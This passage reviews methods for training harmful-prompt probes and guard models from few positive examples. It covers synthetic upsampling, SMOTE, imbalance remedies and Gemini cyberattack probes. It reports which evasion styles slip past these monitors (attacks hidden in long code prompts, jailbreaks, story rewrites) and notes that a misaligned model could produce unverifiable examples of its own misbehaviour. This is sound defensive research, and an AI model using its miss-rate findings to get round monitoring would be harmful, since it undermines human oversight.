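With b² = 400, twofold upsampling is best, and twentyfold loses most of the benefit. With b² = 800, even twofold upsampling barely helps. Real generators probably do worse than the formula suggests, because their examples are not independent. The researchers read the generated spam and found some very similar emails, which the check for exact repetition could not catch. The procedure may also reinforce patterns in its own output, because later requests include earlier synthetic emails. At twentyfold upsampling from ten emails, the last request shows the model ten real emails and about 185 synthetic ones.

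The differences between probe types partly fit this explanation. Cosine probes, which depend directly on the class averages, got much worse with heavy upsampling. Linear probes gained moderately, and the gain tapered off at the highest factors. Sparse-autoencoder probes kept improving even at tenfold and twentyfold upsampling. They may be less sensitive to the generator's style if that style mostly affects latents the probes ignore, but the study did not test this. On text messages, threefold to fivefold upsampling tended to help, while higher factors gave no consistent benefit and sometimes made detection worse.

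### How far the spam result reaches

The reported gain is probably somewhat too high. Tyagi and Heimersheim report the best of several upsampling factors for the best five of 13 probes, and a developer with ten positive examples could not know in advance which factor or probes would do best. They average over ten random selections of data but give no confidence interval for the gain.

Because the test sets are balanced, they also don't measure how well the probes would perform on ordinary traffic. If the gain in recall carried over to the running example, the probe would catch about ten more of the 100 harmful prompts in a million. At a 1% false positive rate, it would still raise about 10,000 false alarms.

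The spam task was also easier than it looks. The researchers wanted to test whether a probe could read information already present in the model, so they kept only the emails that Gemma classified correctly when asked directly. Asking Gemma would have given perfect accuracy on this test set. In harm detection, the prompts that the model misclassifies are often the ones a developer most wants to catch.

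GPT-4o-mini was also trained on plenty of spam. A new kind of attack, or deception by a model more capable than the generator, might be much harder to imitate. Tyagi and Heimersheim also point out that if a misaligned model is the only system that can produce examples of its own misbehaviour, people can't easily check whether those examples are realistic or varied.

Choosing a larger model to monitor may reduce the need for synthetic positives. In spam tests with Qwen3 models, larger ones often needed fewer positives to reach the same performance. There were exceptions, such as the 1.7-billion-parameter model beating the 4-billion-parameter one on text messages.

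### Do generated texts beat copied ones?

Other work on text classification is less favourable to generated examples. *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (2026) compares ways of adding training texts for rare classes. One of them, EmbSMOTE, retrieves training texts from the rare class and adds copies of them, although its name suggests interpolation. It matched or outperformed every method that used a language model to write new texts.

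The paper attributes this to label errors. A generated text can no longer fit its class but still carry that class's label, which shifts the classifier's boundary in the wrong direction, whereas a retrieved text keeps its original label. The disadvantage of generated texts was greatest in classes with 20 to 250 real examples and less pronounced in smaller classes.

This is compatible with the spam result, since Tyagi and Heimersheim never started from more than ten real positives. *Geometric Filtering of LLM-Generated Samples for Few-Shot Text Classification* (2026) also cites earlier work in which examples generated by language models helped less once each class had more than 20 real ones. Twenty is only a rough guide, because the threshold must depend on how varied the class is. A generator might add more to ten prompts from a single attacker than to ten prompts about ten different attacks.

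### Interpolated toxic comments

*CoGate-LSTM* (Mohammad, 2025) applied SMOTE to vectors representing toxic comments. The data were 159,571 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, with six labels including insults, identity hate and threats. Only about 0.3% of the comments were threats. The detector combined vectors from three frozen text models, including BERT, and passed them through a recurrent network. Training used both SMOTE and a focal loss with class weights.

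Mohammad measured each component's contribution by removing or replacing it while keeping everything else fixed. Macro-F1 fell from 0.881 to 0.872 without SMOTE, and to 0.867 when plain cross-entropy replaced focal loss. The largest drop, 0.042, came from removing a gate that gives more weight to tokens whose vectors point in a learned toxic direction.

The SMOTE comparison kept the weighted loss in place, so it shows what interpolation added to a detector that already corrected for imbalance. The gain in F1 was small, at 0.009. The full detector's 95% confidence interval (0.873 to 0.889) lies just above the score without SMOTE, and the paper gives no interval for the difference. F1 also depends on the decision threshold, so without AUROC or recall at a fixed false positive rate, the gain could reflect a slightly better threshold rather than a better ranking of inputs.

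It's also unclear whether the gain came from rare labels, since the paper doesn't give the scores for threats or identity hate without SMOTE. The full detector's F1 scores for the six labels average 0.79, so the reported macro-F1 of 0.881 can't be their plain average. The paper also doesn't explain how SMOTE interpolates between comments of different lengths, each of which is a sequence of token vectors.

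*Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026) provides even less evidence on this point. It applies SMOTE to word-frequency vectors and matches the synthetic vectors to texts by cosine similarity. It treats SMOTE and a weighted loss as one configuration, so its results don't show the effect of each.

### Six remedies for imbalance in guard models

A guard model is a separate classifier that checks the prompts or responses of a chat model. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five guard models to recognise harmful responses. Seven open models answered about 6,000 prompts, and a language model labelled the resulting 41,944 pairs of prompt and response. Only 3.66% of the pairs were harmful.

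The study compared six ways of dealing with this imbalance:

- plain cross-entropy
- a class-weighted loss
- oversampling harmful pairs until they made up 20% of the training set
- undersampling harmless pairs to reach the same 20%
- oversampling combined with class weights
- focal loss

For each guard, Mishra and colleagues chose the strategy with the highest recall on validation data and used F1 to decide between strategies within 0.02 of each other. The table shows the chosen strategies and their test results.

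| Guard | Chosen strategy | AUPRC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | Plain cross-entropy | 0.683 | 64.4% | 75.5% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | Oversampling | 0.646 | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Class-weighted loss | 0.885 | 74.9% | 87.6% |
| WildGuard 7B | Oversampling | 0.685 | 57.6% | 75.9% |
| LAYA | Focal loss | 0.706 | 60.3% | 71.5% |

No strategy was consistently best. The paper states that plain fine-tuning works poorly under this imbalance, yet plain cross-entropy worked best for DeBERTa. Undersampling and weighted oversampling were never best. The paper reports only the best strategies' scores, so the margins could be large or negligible. Choosing by recall may also favour a strategy that flags more inputs over one that ranks them better. Llama Guard's high score is weak evidence about class weighting, because the guards differ in size, design and earlier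 training.

Oversampling here does not appear to involve synthetic examples, so its two wins are not evidence for generated data. These guards were also trained on many more harmful examples than a probe with ten positives. The training set held about 1,100 harmful pairs, although these came from far fewer distinct prompts because all seven models answered each prompt. The imbalance ratio was about 26.

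The guards performed better when given the response as well as the prompt. When Mishra and colleagues withheld the response at test time, AUPRC fell by 0.19 to 0.31 for four of the guards, and Llama Guard's fell from 0.885 to 0.052. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, since the guards had been trained on prompts with responses. The first 30% of the response was enough to reach about 85% to 95% of the AUPRC achieved with the full response. A developer who can monitor responses as they are generated may gain more from doing so than from trying another way of balancing the prompts.

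The guards' precision would also be much lower on rarer harms. Llama Guard's results imply a false positive rate of about 1.1%. If one interaction in 10,000 were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, its precision would fall from 75% to 0.8%.

### What production demands

Kramár and colleagues at Google trained probes for Gemini to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Outside a benchmark, a detector has to distinguish these requests from questions asked by people who defend computer systems, which they closely resemble, and from common programming requests, with which they share features.

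They chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates on validation data. The weights were 50 for the false positive rate on ordinary prompts, 5 for the rate of missed attacks, and 2 for the false positive rate on harmless security questions. These weights apply to rates, not to individual prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, missing one attack counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms on ordinary prompts, even though the false positive rate on those prompts has ten times the weight of the rate of missed attacks.

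All the test sets differed from the training data. Some attacks were embedded in very long prompts full of code, some used known jailbreaks, and others were requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story. The table gives the main error rates. An "alarm" column shows the share of harmless prompts flagged, and a "missed" column the share of attacks not flagged.

| Detector | Alarms, ordinary prompts | Alarms, long prompts | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | Missed, jailbreaks | Missed, rewritten attacks |
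|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.01% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Attention probe with a sliding window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
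| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

Averaging token scores is nearly useless for detecting short attacks in long prompts. A 100-token attack in a 900,000-token prompt contributes about 0.01% of the average score, so the linear probe missed almost all of these attacks. Adding more short positive examples would not fix this.

Adding long prompts to the training set cut the share of long attacks that the attention probe missed from 87.9% to 1.3%. This improvement was far larger than any from SMOTE or spam upsampling, and it came from adding a kind of input that the original data lacked. The long attacks in the test were artificial, made by placing real harmful requests before, after or between collections of code. If the long training prompts were made in the same way, the probe may have learned some features of that construction.

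Changing the probe's design worked almost as well, without new examples. The sliding-window probe computes a weighted average for every ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest average. After training on short prompts, it missed only 3.0% of long attacks, whereas training the attention probe on long prompts took 22 times as much compute. Kramár and colleagues chose the sliding-window probe for their later experiments.

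Rewritten attacks remained difficult for most detectors. Neither the training nor the validation data included them, so the study doesn't show whether training on generated rewrites would help. Such training would be a natural use of synthetic positives, provided the test included rewrites by people or by a different model.

These probes were also trained on more positives than many developers have. The listed training mixture contains 1,969 attacks and 1,206 ordinary prompts, after the researchers reduced the amount of cyber data to balance it. The training data also included harmless security questions, but the paper doesn't list them separately, so the exact ratio is uncertain. The researchers also trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data, which included 483 short attacks. A developer with ten positives could not reliably choose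 the best probe this way.

### Getting more from the same positives

Even the sliding-window probe would raise about 7,000 false alarms in a million mostly harmless prompts, while catching 91 of 100 short attacks. Kramár and colleagues therefore combine a probe with a larger model, Gemini. The system accepts prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Flash alone, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the improvement is uncertain.

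An operator can instead raise precision by having a second classifier check every alarm. Suppose the probe catches 90 of the 100 attacks in a million prompts and raises 9,999 false alarms. A second classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate on these cases would leave 81 attacks and about 100 false alarms, raising precision from 0.9% to 45%. In practice, both classifiers are likely to misclassify the same harmless security questions, so the gain would be smaller.

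A developer can also change which activations the probe uses. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) follows the user's message with a short instruction asking the language model to classify the input, then gives the probe an activation from that point. This raised AUROC by up to about 0.04 on inputs unlike the training data. Even instructions with meaningless class names helped, but instructions that were off-topic or only asked for attention did little. The best instruction varied with the model and the type of probe.

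This can't be compared directly with the 0.026 from spam upsampling, since the tasks and test data differ. But adding a second classifier or an instruction requires no new positive examples and avoids the risk that the probe learns a generator's style. A study of synthetic examples should include both methods as baselines.

### The missing experiment

As of October 2026, no published work appears to have tested latent oversampling on language-model activations for detecting harmful prompts. Related detectors use simpler corrections. For example, *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (2026) adds multilingual training data and then gives minority examples more weight in the loss. Khatri and colleagues trained their probes on large labelled collections without oversampling.

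Their work with Llama-3.1-8B would still be a good starting point. Their probe reached an F1 of 99% on WildJailbreak, so that dataset is probably too easy. AEGIS 2.0 leaves more room for improvement, with an F1 of 83.5%, and labels 12 kinds of hazard. A researcher could treat one hazard as the rare class, keep 3 to 100 of its prompts for training, and reserve the rest for testing. The harmless prompts should include many that merely sound dangerous. The table lists the training sets to compare.

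| Training positives | Purpose of the comparison |
|---|---|
| Real prompts with a tuned class weight | The baseline to beat |
| Copies of the real prompts | Check that extra weight alone explains no gain |
| SMOTE vectors | Test interpolation |
| Vectors with variation borrowed from other hazards | Test whether related classes help |
| Prompts written by a language model | Test outside knowledge |
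| The same, with harmless prompts from the same model | Remove the effect of the generator's style |
| Additional real prompts | Express each gain as a number of real positives |

Every version should give the positives the same total weight. Otherwise, a generator could improve the results only by adding weight to the positives, as a class weight would. The researcher would also have to set aside the test prompts before generating any examples.

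The penalty needs particular care. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) trains harmfulness probes on 450 examples with 3,584 or 4,096 coordinates each. It rescales every coordinate to the same variance because the penalty's effect otherwise varies erratically from layer to layer. Ten positives are too few to choose a penalty or an upsampling factor, but the researcher could choose both on hazards with plenty of examples and keep them fixed for the rare one.

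Since interpolated points barely change a linear probe, a fair test of SMOTE should also include a small neural network. Comparison with a classifier that uses only words would show whether the activations add anything. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, probes for unsafe prompts reached AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93 on one collection but only 0.67 to 0.84 on an independent one, where a word-based classifier reached 0.64.

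The main result should be recall at false positive rates of 1% and 0.1%. With 100,000 harmless test prompts, 100 lie above the threshold at 0.1%, so the measured rate would vary randomly by about 10% of its value. The choice of the ten training positives could matter more. If it typically changed the gain in recall by 15 percentage points, the standard error would be almost five points with ten repetitions and 1.5 points with 100. Within each repetition, every method should use the same real positives.

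Finally, the test should separate two kinds of scarcity. In one version, the ten positives would be a random sample of the rare hazard. In the other, they would all come from one narrow part of it, such as a single type of scam. The test positives for the parts missing from training should come from real users or human attackers, because a probe could score well on prompts from the generator that made the synthetic training examples just by recognising that generator's style.
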